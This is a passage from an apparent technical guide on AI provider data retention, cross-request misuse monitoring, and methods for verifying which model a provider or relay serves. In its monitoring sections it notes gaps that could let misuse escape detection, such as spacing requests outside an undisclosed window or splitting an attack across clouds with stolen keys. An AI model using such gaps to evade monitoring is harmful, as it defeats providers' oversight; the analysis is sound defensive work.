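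Some headlines from that week overstated the change. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026), for example, reports in its text that EFS would "eventually" give customers the protections of ZDR. The 30-day rule remained the default, and Anthropic applied it to Fable 5.2 in November.

EFS became available on 23 November, when Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. It is a public beta, and Pogorelec lists the Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud as supported, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. A company that wants to use Fable 5.2 in early December therefore has up to three options:

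- Standard retention, under which the company that holds the content keeps it for at least 30 days. This is open to all commercial customers.
- EFS, for eligible organisations on the supported platforms.
- Temporary ZDR, for eligible organisations' "own internal business applications". Anthropic can change or withdraw it.

The last option may not cover the claims assistant, because clerks at 40 other companies use it. Anthropic allows certain products built on Claude to extend ZDR to their business customers under agreed terms, so the insurer would have to ask for such an agreement.

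The state of OpenAI's rollout is less clear. OpenAI planned to start it in September and now documents two versions of PSP as existing arrangements, but the documentation doesn't give the number of customers using either version or list models that require one.

### How the two designs work

Both systems add a second stage to the usual checks. Classifiers first check each exchange on its own. The prompt and answer are then stored, and monitoring software analyzes them together with earlier ones and raises an alert if it finds a suspicious pattern. The designs differ mainly in who stores the text and who receives the alert.

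| | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | OpenAI's Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer | OpenAI |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer controls the storage | The customer, under the August preview |
| What reads the content | Automated monitoring run by Anthropic, AWS or Google | OpenAI's automated monitoring | OpenAI's automated monitoring |
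| What the alert contains | A "Safety Case" for the customer, without prompts or answers | A full alert for the customer; only category and severity for OpenAI | The same, under the August preview |
| Who reviews it | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, though OpenAI can act on the signal | The same, unless the law requires human review |

The EFS column describes a customer that has enabled customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. Anthropic makes these three separate options, so a company could truthfully claim to use EFS while Anthropic still held its content. The insurer should therefore record which of the three it has enabled and when.

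A Safety Case contains no text, so an analyst at the insurer has to find the conversation in the insurer's own storage, using the provider's request ID. Security teams can collect the cases through an API and feed them into their existing alert systems, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to provide the staff to review the alerts.

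Suppose OpenAI's monitoring mistakes the insurer's letters about cars stolen with copied electronic keys for help with hacking. OpenAI would see a category and a severity level, and could use them to decide whether to restrict the insurer. To appeal, the insurer might have to show OpenAI the letters, even though it had chosen PSP so that OpenAI's staff wouldn't see them. The insurer could withhold them, but that would weaken its appeal.

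Anthropic doesn't charge customers for EFS, but their cloud provider charges for storage, reads, writes and data transfers. Photographs would again make up most of the volume. If the insurer sent 500,000 requests a day to Fable 5.2, each with a 2 MB photograph, 30 days of content would take up about 30 TB. The monitoring also has to read this content, which could add to the bill.

### What the keys can prove

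A customer can collect some evidence of its own by managing its encryption keys. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that a customer can create a key in its own cloud account, and that the cloud provider's audit log then records every operation Anthropic performs with it. If the log shows that Anthropic used the key on a day when the insurer sent no requests, the insurer can ask why.

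The log may not show which letters the software opened. In a separate key-management product, OpenAI uses envelope encryption, in which OpenAI generates a data key to encrypt the content and the customer's key encrypts the data key. To read the content, OpenAI asks the customer's cloud to decrypt the data key. The customer's log records that request, but the software could use the decrypted data key on more than one document. OpenAI's documentation doesn't establish that PSP uses the same method.

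A key log can't establish that only software read the text after decryption. The Chinese trade publication CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who considers PSP's design entirely feasible and sees verification as the hard part. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the OpenAI engineer Tetali suggests attestation and confidential computing, which runs software in protected hardware, as ways to give stronger guarantees than a written policy. He also lists problems with these designs, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Customers that check the monitoring software have to check it again after each update.

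### What remains undisclosed

Both companies have published more about who can see the content than about how well the monitoring works. Neither announcement gives a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or a comparison with checks on single requests. Cross-request monitoring probably catches more, but an outsider can't estimate how much more.

EFS analyses a "rolling window" of traffic. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic hadn't disclosed the window's length, which matters because an attacker could space out requests so that they don't fall within the same window. Anthropic also hadn't explained why standard retention should last 30 days instead of, for example, ten. In its announcement, it didn't say whether it receives a copy of each alert or what happens if a customer ignores one.

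It is also unclear whether EFS can link suspicious requests from different customers when each holds its own data. If it can't, one person using keys stolen from five companies might look like five unrelated problems. Anthropic wants to correlate activity "across time and accounts", but a company can have many accounts, so this may not mean accounts at different companies.

OpenAI's August preview doesn't specify how long customers must keep content or list the categories of alert. OpenAI's documentation refers customers to a guide on storage requirements and a technical white paper on PSP, and the insurer should check both for these details before signing. It should also ask who controls the keys for Private Retention. OpenAI promised in the preview that customers would, but it describes the logs only as encrypted and held on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. For one recent interface,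 the Decisions API, OpenAI discloses that Private Retention may keep a sample of requests as well as flagged content.

Anthropic has become less specific about how it protects data under standard retention. In June, its policy linked to a technical white paper on the threats to retained data and the controls that protect it, and Anthropic promised that reviewers' tools would prevent them from exporting, copying or downloading conversations. The replacement policy has neither the link nor the promise. The tools may not have changed, but a customer that relied on the promise should ask for it in its contract.

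### Bedrock's ordered retention modes

Amazon Bedrock turns a customer's retention policy into a setting that can block requests. AWS defines four modes, in order from least to most permissive:

none < default < aws_review < provider_data_share

| Mode | What the customer permits |
|---|---|
| "none" | No retention |
| "default" | Whatever retention the model requires, without human review |
| "aws_review" | Retention by AWS, and review by its staff if the model requires it |
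| "provider_data_share" (legacy) | Sharing with the model's developer, which AWS doesn't currently do |

Each model has a minimum mode, and a request works only if the customer's mode is at or above it. The minimum is "aws_review" for Claude Fable 5 and "none" for Claude Opus 4.8. If the insurer sets "aws_review", it can use both models, but AWS keeps content only from the calls to Fable 5.

A fifth value, "inherit", leaves the decision to a broader setting. Bedrock checks the project's setting, then the account's setting for that region, then the model's default, and uses the first value that isn't "inherit". A project can therefore override its account. If an administrator sets the insurer's account to "none" and a developer sets one project to "aws_review", that project can call Fable 5 and AWS will keep the content.

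To prevent this, the insurer can use a service control policy that stops anyone from choosing a mode other than "none". The policy needs rules for two sets of permissions, because Bedrock's newer endpoint, bedrock-mantle, has its own. The older endpoint, bedrock-runtime, has no projects and uses the account's retention setting. If the insurer moved an application from bedrock-mantle to bedrock-runtime, its project's retention setting would no longer apply.

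When Fable 5 launched in June, customers had to select the most permissive mode, "provider_data_share", to use it. *AI so smart it's being 'monitored'?* (2026), a personal blog post from 10 June, describes this option as sharing all prompts and answers with Anthropic. The post is a weak source, and Anthropic promised in its policy that month that retained data would stay in the customer's AWS environment. AWS has since introduced "aws_review" and made the older mode a legacy setting. It now states that it does not share content with model developers "today", and that its own staff carry out any review a developer requires.

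That wording doesn't settle whether AWS shared anything in the summer, so an insurer that turned the option on in June should ask AWS. It should also switch to "aws_review", even though AWS says existing customers don't need to. The old setting still permits AWS to share content, so the insurer would already have agreed if AWS started doing so. An auditor who found "provider_data_share" in the settings might also reasonably conclude that Anthropic had the photographs.

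### One model, several holders of evidence

Under standard retention, the company that handles the prompts and answers on each route also keeps copies of them. EFS moves this content to the customer's storage, but on Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud provider still runs the monitoring.

So evidence of a single misuse of Fable 5.2 may be in several places. Suppose a thief steals two of the insurer's provider keys and sends half of an attack through Bedrock and half through Google Cloud. AWS and Google would each see half of the requests, and each half might look harmless. Anthropic, which presumably knows most about how people misuse its models, might see only what Google passes to its safety staff, if anything.

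The thief's requests would bypass the gateway, so the insurer would have to combine the clouds' call logs and any Safety Cases itself. It should send both companies' alerts to the same team, with the time, model and credential in a common format.

### The arguments over retention

Anthropic's main argument is that a monitor can't detect a pattern across requests it has already discarded. Gogia agrees that such a system has to keep some record. But the provider doesn't have to hold a complete copy. Call logs and counts of refusals are enough for some patterns, and EFS itself relies on copies that customers hold. Anthropic's willingness to offer EFS is good evidence that provider-held copies weren't essential for these customers, although Anthropic took from June to November to offer an alternative.

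The distillation campaigns are a reason to look for misuse across accounts, but they are a weak argument against ZDR for established companies. Providers approve customers for ZDR individually, so the 24,000 fraudulent accounts probably didn't have it. Stolen credentials are a better argument, because a bank that has passed every check can still have a key stolen, and the thief's requests then get the same privacy as the bank's.

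People who favour provider-held content can also argue that somebody has to check the alerts. Anthropic accepts that a human reviewer can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. Under EFS, the reviewer works for the customer. The customer may have rules about who can read medical records or legal advice, and already has staff cleared to do so. This should work well when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen key or an agent that exceeds its instructions. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, or if the employee reading the alerts is the one misusing the model. OpenAI's design handles these cases slightly better, because OpenAI also gets a signal and can act on it.

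One argument against retaining content is that a copy can leak or end up in court. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* cites the ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had to hand over in the New York Times case. Providers can reply that they encrypt the content, restrict access and normally delete it after 30 days, but a preservation order can override the deletion.

Moving the copy to the customer's cloud shifts that risk to the insurer. A court could order the insurer to produce its stored letters instead, and the insurer would have to protect them from thieves. Popular AI argued in August, before the announcement, that where a mandatory copy is kept is a separate question from whether it exists at all. Gogia similarly says that PSP moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. He also warns that PSP is not a forensic record, so it doesn't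 replace the insurer's own content log.

This makes customer-held storage the better option for the insurer. It already has to keep claims and letters for its own purposes, so another copy under its control adds less risk than a copy at each provider. A company that keeps no content of its own, such as a service for confidential legal advice, would lose more if content had to be kept. It might reasonably choose a less capable model that is still available with ZDR.

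### What "zero retention" still allows

ZDR is a promise about particular content, on particular features, for as long as the provider offers it. The exceptions below come mostly from OpenAI, which documents them in the most detail:

- **Features that need storage.** ZDR doesn't cover uploaded files, batch jobs, fine-tuning or saved conversations. If the insurer processed a day's claims as an overnight batch, OpenAI would keep data from it until somebody deleted it.
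- **Short-lived copies.** Background mode, which lets a program collect a long answer later, stores the response for about ten minutes. OpenAI keeps audio output for an hour, and cached prompt data can also outlast the request.
- **Suspected child abuse images.** OpenAI keeps these for manual review.
- **Other companies' tools.** If the assistant sends part of a claim to an outside tool, such as a vehicle-history service, that company's retention rules apply.
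- **Information about the request.** OpenAI's promise doesn't cover usage and billing records, or the alerts that PSP sends to OpenAI.
- **Changes to the arrangement.** OpenAI can make a model ineligible for a particular customer's ZDR, with advance written notice.

The same code can also behave differently on two platforms. If a program asks OpenAI's API to store a response under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI ignores that instruction and answers anyway. Bedrock's "none" mode rejects the request and doesn't allow background mode. In "default" mode, AWS may keep a copy of a response for safety review even if the program asks AWS not to store it, and the customer can't retrieve that copy.

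If the insurer's contracts said that "our AI provider keeps nothing", they would therefore be wrong for many requests. The insurer should instead list each model and platform it uses, including fallback models, along with who may hold the content and for how long. It should also promise to tell its clients before any of that changes.

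## Checking from outside that the named model answered

The insurer's logs record only the serving model that the provider or a relay reported. If either swaps models without disclosing it, the customer can find out only by testing the answers or with help from someone who has the weights or controls the hardware.

### What an audit compares

Models choose their words partly at random, so one answer can't be right or wrong for a given model. An auditor instead compares how often each possible answer appears. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, write P_spec(y | x) for the probability that the specified model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y | x) for the same probability at the endpoint. If the provider is honest,

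H₀: P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x.

The alternative, H₁, is that the two differ for at least some prompts. A provider that swaps only a share ε of its answers produces a mixture,

P_actual = (1 − ε) P_spec + ε P_sub,

where P_sub belongs to the substitute model. A small ε saves the provider less money but is much harder to detect. The power of a test is its chance of catching a real swap, and its false-alarm rate is its chance of accusing an honest provider.

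Taken literally, H₀ is false for almost every honest provider. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result, and that order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that sent one prompt to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different texts, even though it always chose its most likely next token. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of two small models, and never got an exact match.

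Providers also choose settings such as the temperature (the amount of randomness), penalties for repetition and a default system prompt, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* therefore defines an endpoint as honest if the claimed model could have produced its answers under at least one of a set of legitimate configurations. Somebody has to decide which configurations are legitimate, and customers may disagree. For example, a customer who pays for full numerical precision may object to a quantised copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits.

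Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared providers that offered the same model, and their test, IRIS, flagged 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to real differences in precision and low-level software, which an auditor could mistake for fraud.

### How many requests a test needs

If a relay substitutes 10% of the insurer's answers at random, a random sample of 29 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one substituted answer, because 1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95. If the relay substitutes only 0.8% of answers, or 8,000 of the insurer's million a day, a 95% chance requires 373 requests.

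These numbers would be enough if the auditor could recognise a substituted answer on sight. But most letters about a dented door could have come from either model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin call an answer that looks untypical of the claimed model a "tell". If the claimed model produces tells at a rate α and the substitute at a rate q, the endpoint produces them at a rate of

(1 − ε)α + εq.

Suppose 5% of the claimed model's answers are tells, and 30% of the substitute's. Substituting 10% of answers then raises the overall rate only from 5% to 7.5%. With 0.8% substitution, it rises to 5.2%. The table shows how many requests an auditor needs for a 95% chance of success, allowing 5% false alarms in the last column:

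| Share substituted | To include one substituted answer | To see a tell, if the claimed model never produces one | To notice the higher rate of tells, if 5% of the claimed model's answers are tells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 99 | About 1,000 |
| 0.8% | 373 | 1,247 | About 130,000 |

Most of the extra queries are needed because the claimed model sometimes gives odd answers too. A good test therefore checks for something the claimed model almost never does but the substitute does often.

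### Tests that need only the answers

The obvious test, asking the model what it is, is unreliable. Cai and colleagues asked each of several models 500 times and at best learned the model's family and developer. Direct questions about its size or precision worked less than 5% of the time. Models from companies other than Meta usually said they were Llama when a system prompt told them so.

Public benchmarks are not much better at detecting a quantised copy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% at full precision and 77.84% when quantised. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

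Cai and colleagues then trained classifiers to recognise a model by its writing style. Earlier researchers had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and large and small versions of one model with about 80%. Cai and colleagues' classifiers did no better than chance at telling a model from its quantised copy, even with 10,000 training examples of each.

Another method, model equality testing, takes many answers from each endpoint and measures how similar they are:

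MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

Here a and a′ are answers from the trusted endpoint, b and b′ are answers from the suspect one, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If the endpoints differ, answers from the same endpoint tend to agree more than answers from different ones, and the total is above zero. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the answers came from a quantised copy, the test flagged the endpoint about as often as it would flag an honest one.

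Quantisation is a hard case, and a completely different model is much easier to catch. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, do this with very simple questions. Models that have to pick a number, letter or colour at random have favourites, and the favourites differ from model to model. The auditor sends five such prompts 1,000 times each to an endpoint it trusts and 50 times each to the relay. For each prompt, it compares the counts using Pearson's statistic,

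χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected,

where the expected counts assume that both endpoints have the same preferences. This gives a p-value for each prompt, and the auditor combines the five:

T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − p)].

One very small p-value is enough to make T large. This helps if the relay recognises some of the prompts and sends them to the real model.

Miao and colleagues took 16 models from ten families, substituted each one for each of the others, and ran 1,000 audits for each of the 240 pairs. They examined costs and accuracy more closely for four claimed models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. With 250 requests, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time for all four. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the reusable set of 5,000 reference answers between $0.06 and $0.96.

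Wrongly flagging an honest relay hardly affects the 99.5% figure, because for each claimed model it is an average over 15 substitutes and only one honest endpoint. A test that wrongly flagged the honest endpoint one time in 20 could still score 99.7%.

Changes in settings are a bigger problem. Miao and colleagues kept the claimed model but changed its system prompt, temperature or output format. Instructions such as "answer in JSON" (a structured data format) made the test flag DeepSeek Flash in at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more robust, passing at least 69% of audits after minor changes. A failed audit therefore shows that the relay's service differs from the trusted one, but the model may be the same.

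The test also has trouble with a relay that substitutes another model on only some requests. A request to pick a colour looks nothing like an insurance claim, so a relay could learn to recognise test requests and send them to the named model. Miao and colleagues leave that problem to future work and studied partial substitution only in simulations.

IRIS uses a similar method, asking for random numbers and strings. Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested it on partial substitution, where another model gives only some of the answers. When that share was 30%, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. The average excludes pairs of models that the test couldn't distinguish well enough. Zhang, Zhang and Qin also cite evidence that someone can train a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

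A relay can also cheat by making the right model reason less before answering. The insurer would then get hastier assessments, but an identity test would still pass. IRIS excludes this case on the grounds that a relay charging by the token gains nothing from it. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) argues that some relays charge in other ways, and that a relay can alter the token counts it reports.

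### Scoring ordinary answers with the model's weights

API-TAIL also needs only text from the endpoint, but the auditor must have a copy of the claimed model, so it works only for models with public weights. Its advantage is that it can use ordinary requests, which a relay can't easily recognise as tests.

The auditor feeds each answer to its own copy and records how surprising each token is, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. It then subtracts the average surprise the model expected at that point, adds up the differences, and divides by their standard deviation:

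z = Σ (surprise − expected surprise) / √(Σ variance).

If the claimed model wrote an answer, its z should usually be near zero. A different temperature at the provider shifts all the scores together, so the auditor finds the temperature at which they balance around zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the test flags an endpoint if more than five of 200 answers score above 3. The researchers set this limit by running the model themselves under 19 configurations and taking the highest limit that any configuration required.

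To measure false alarms, the researchers collected answers from 26 ordinary endpoints that they classified as honest, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, below the 10% they had set as acceptable. When they left the penalties that some providers apply out of the configurations, the rate at the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% for short answers.

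To measure power, they mixed real answers from substitute models with answers they had generated from the claimed model. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the chance of detection was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. A selection shows how much depends on the substitute:

| Claimed model and answer length | Substitute | Detected with 200 requests | Detected with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
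| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

The first three rows are the discouraging ones, because a provider that kept running the previous release without disclosing it would be substituting the model hardest to tell from the new one.

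Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. When the researchers calibrated model equality testing and another existing test on the same configurations, neither ever detected 10% substitution by the main substitutes in the short-answer experiments. An endpoint documented as adding its own system prompt failed API-TAIL in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Whether these failures are false alarms depends on what the customer believes it is buying.

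### When the API returns probabilities

Some APIs report the probability the model assigned to each token. An auditor who has the named model's weights can run the same text through it and compare the probabilities. This gives evidence at every token instead of one verdict per answer. Cai and colleagues consider it the strongest of the software methods they tested, but still not accurate enough, because the probabilities vary with the hardware and software even when the model is the same.

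A provider can also stop reporting probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20 probabilities for each token, while Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none. Several companies had already restricted related features after researchers used those features to reconstruct information the companies wanted to keep private. A dishonest provider could also return genuine probabilities only when it suspects an audit.

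### Recomputing the answer

Someone with the model's weights can also check whether it would have produced a particular answer. The model has to generate an answer one token at a time, but a checker already has the whole text and can process it in one pass, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times faster.

In Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues' *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider helps by saving a fingerprint of the model's internal activity. The procedure has three steps:

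1. While the model writes, the provider takes the 128 largest values in its final internal layer, once every 32 tokens.
2. It encodes them as a polynomial, which takes up 258 bytes, and sends this with the answer.
3. The checker runs the model on the finished text, recomputes the values and counts how many differ substantially.

The checker rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 values have a different exponent (the part of a number that gives its rough size), or if the finer digits differ too much. In tests across several chips and software versions, genuine answers had at most 28 exponent mismatches, and answers from a different model had at least 125. The method also detected hidden system prompts, including one that told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement, which produced at least 95 mismatches. It made no errors in these tests, and saving the fingerprint added only 0.26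 milliseconds per token.

The main weakness is that the fingerprint doesn't show which model wrote the text. Both papers point out that a provider can have a small model write the letter, then run the large model over it once and save a valid fingerprint. The provider still has to run the large model, but a single pass is cheaper than using it to write the letter. TOPLOC also has only a thin margin for detecting 8-bit precision.

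Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words as well. The provider and the checker agree on a random seed, which fixes the noise g that the software adds when it chooses a token. The software gives each possible token i a score,

z(i) = ℓ(i) + T·g(i),

where ℓ(i) is the model's own preference and T is the temperature, and picks the token with the highest score. The checker repeats the calculation. If the provider's token is t and the checker's is t*, the discrepancy is

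δ = z(t*) − z(t),

which is zero when they agree. With an honest provider, they agree on more than 98% of tokens, and the rest are usually near-ties. A provider that used another model would keep choosing tokens with clearly lower scores.

Token-DiFR could distinguish 4-bit quantisation from the model served as specified almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting reduced precision in the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method sometimes couldn't distinguish the smallest changes, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, from normal differences between chips. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for the large one to check.

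Most providers would have to share their sampling method and accept a seed before a customer could check ordinary traffic this way. At temperature zero there is no random noise, so the customer can check an open model without the provider's help. But a dishonest provider could serve the right model at temperature zero and a different one at other temperatures.

In principle, a provider could prove mathematically that it ran the right calculation without revealing the weights. Ong and colleagues estimate that for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, an existing system would take about 23 days to produce the proof and 18 days to check it.

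### What attestation proves

Attestation replaces these statistical tests with a signed statement from the hardware. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip whose contents the machine's operator can't read or change. Recent Nvidia GPUs have this feature. A customer would typically check a service in these steps:

1. When the service starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads.
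2. The hardware signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has vouched for.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with one for software that independent experts have examined.
4. The customer sends its prompt over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

If the examined software also checks a hash of the weights before loading them, the statement covers the weights too. It can also cover a system prompt or precision setting included in the measured software. A relay that randomly swapped one answer in 125 would be very hard to catch with text tests, but it couldn't make the swap inside an attested service without changing the hash. If the fourth step were skipped, however, the relay could show a genuine statement from one machine and answer from another.

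The protection slows inference moderately. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one GPU with and without it. For a single user, protection reduced output by 15%, from 117 to 99 tokens a second. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a provider operates, it reduced output by only 3% and delayed the first token by 11 milliseconds, or 16%.

The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever examined the software. For a closed model, it also has to trust the developer, because only Anthropic can say which hash belongs to Claude Fable 5. The hash would still help the insurer show that the weights were the same in September and November, even if it couldn't show which model they belonged to. The software's hash doesn't show which country the machine is in.

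The main obstacle is that the provider has to offer attestation. A customer can't add it from outside.

### How often relays swap models

The best evidence comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of "shadow APIs". These relays sell access to leading models without documenting where the answers come from, including in countries where the developers don't sell access themselves. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the researchers reported.

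Researchers tested eight models at each of three popular services using LLMmap, a program that identifies models from their answers to a set of questions. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Two of the three services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

Four of the 11 mismatches don't look like fraud, because the match was to a larger or newer model than the customer had requested, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a relay would have little reason to make that swap. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tried the program on six endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged endpoints serving the named model 3% of the time and missed 5% of swaps. Errors at those rates would explain about one of the 11 mismatches. The three services were also chosen partly for their popularity, so the result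 isn't an estimate for relays in general.

A relay can also pass an identity check and still give much less accurate answers than the official service. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through each of the three relays, yet LLMmap identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. Either LLMmap was wrong or the relays had degraded the right model in some way, but the researchers couldn't establish the cause.

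More conventional relays have problems too. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial services and reported unannounced model substitutions, lost conversation history and wrong bills. Their test includes a 25-turn conversation in which the user states a preference, changes it halfway through and asks about it at the end. In each response, they track "system_fingerprint", an identifier that usually changes when the model does, and the number of cached tokens, which drops after a switch because the new model hasn't processed the earlier turns.

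How strongly a failed test suggests a swapped model depends on how often that kind of supplier swaps models. Suppose 40% of shadow endpoints swap models but only 1% of endpoints at large cloud companies do. With LLMmap's error rates, a failed test would correctly indicate a swap about 95% of the time at a shadow endpoint but only about 24% of the time at a large cloud company. There, the insurer should look for another explanation before complaining.

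### Which check the insurer should use

With a closed model such as Claude, the insurer doesn't have the weights, so it can't recompute answers or use API-TAIL. It can use Miao and colleagues' method to compare each cloud with Anthropic's own API. If it buys directly from Anthropic, it has no better source to compare against, but it can collect a reference on the day it approves a snapshot and check for changes later. This also gives it some chance of noticing provider faults that degrade answers.

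At the prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5, testing all eight combinations of model, cloud and location every week would cost about $20 a year. If the test had a 5% false positive rate, it would also produce about 21 false alarms a year. Requiring two failures in a row would reduce that to about one, assuming the errors are independent. Repeating the test doesn't help if a cloud has its own default settings, since the test would fail every time. The insurer should then ask the cloud provider what differs and collect a separate reference.

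Stronger evidence requires help from someone who has the model's weights. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a trusted auditor who holds secret verification material and examines only the user-visible summaries of a model's reasoning. The insurer can't set this up alone, but it could ask for an independent audit when it negotiates a contract.

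**An open-weight model** is the easiest case, and the insurer could use one for routine work such as sorting documents. The insurer should run API-TAIL on a random sample of real requests and add occasional checks at temperature zero. If the provider accepts seeds, Token-DiFR can check ordinary answers as well. The sample should cover busy hours, such as those after a hailstorm, when a provider short of chips has the most reason to use a cheaper model.

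The insurer shouldn't send claims through a relay that won't disclose where its answers come from. If it uses a relay that does, it should compare that relay with the developer's endpoint from an ordinary customer account, both before signing and regularly afterwards. It should also test the relay on its own old claims with known repair costs, because the Gemini results suggest that the right fingerprint doesn't guarantee useful answers. Attestation would be better than any of these tests if the relay offers it all the way to the machine that runs the model.

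Most of these checks come too late for the car-hire firm's complaint. Asking Claude to pick a colour in November can't show which model valued a door in September. If an open model had written the letters, the insurer could still score the saved text. With Claude, only a company that holds the weights could score it, and that company would need the exact prompt and photograph from the insurer's content log.

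## Using the records when something goes wrong

When the car-hire firm complains in November, the insurer doesn't know whether the problem is one bad batch of valuations or a fault that has affected other clients too. It should investigate in a fixed order, partly because a hasty repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

| Step | What the insurer does | Record it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Look for a pattern in complaints, corrections and test results | Complaints with request IDs, and a dated list of every change to the system |
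| Preserve | Suspend deletion for the period and copy anything about to expire | The retention schedule, and the published hashes that show the copy is unaltered |
| Find | List the requests, claims and client firms that the fault could have reached | The gateway's call log and the provider's |
| Contain | Move traffic elsewhere, or stop it | The routes, credentials and fallback rules now in force |
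| Notify | Tell clients, authorities and the provider | A tested contact list, and the claims that belong to each firm |
| Repair | Undo the change and redo the damaged work | Old configuration versions and the content log |
| Verify | Check every route for the same fault | Test results from before and after the repair |

If the assistant is still sending one client's data to another, the insurer should stop it before doing anything else. Saving the current system prompt, routing rules and software version takes only seconds, so somebody should do that even in an emergency. The insurer should also save other records soon, because CloudTrail's 90-day history and the providers' 30-day copies expire even during an investigation.

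### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of an investigation like this. In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic couldn't at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. It found three faults, which overlapped:

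| Fault | Began | Models | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix released on 4 September, and complete on Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud by 16 September |
| Stray characters and obvious errors in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Software sometimes discarded the likeliest next token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

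At first, the misrouting sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, the sharing of work among servers, and many more short requests went to those servers. The share peaked at 16% for one hour on 31 August. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two. During those days, one Sonnet 4 user might get Thai characters in an English answer, another a poor answer from the wrong server, and a third might notice nothing.

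The third fault affected how the software finds the most likely tokens, from which Claude picks one at random. When Claude runs on Google's TPUs, this calculation is spread over several chips, and parts of it ran at different numerical precision. Those parts could give different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic noticed the problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and, believing it had removed the cause, took the workaround out. That exposed a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens.

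The shortcut returned completely wrong results, but only for some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. A customer's log entries for the good and bad answers would have looked the same, because customers don't see the batch size.

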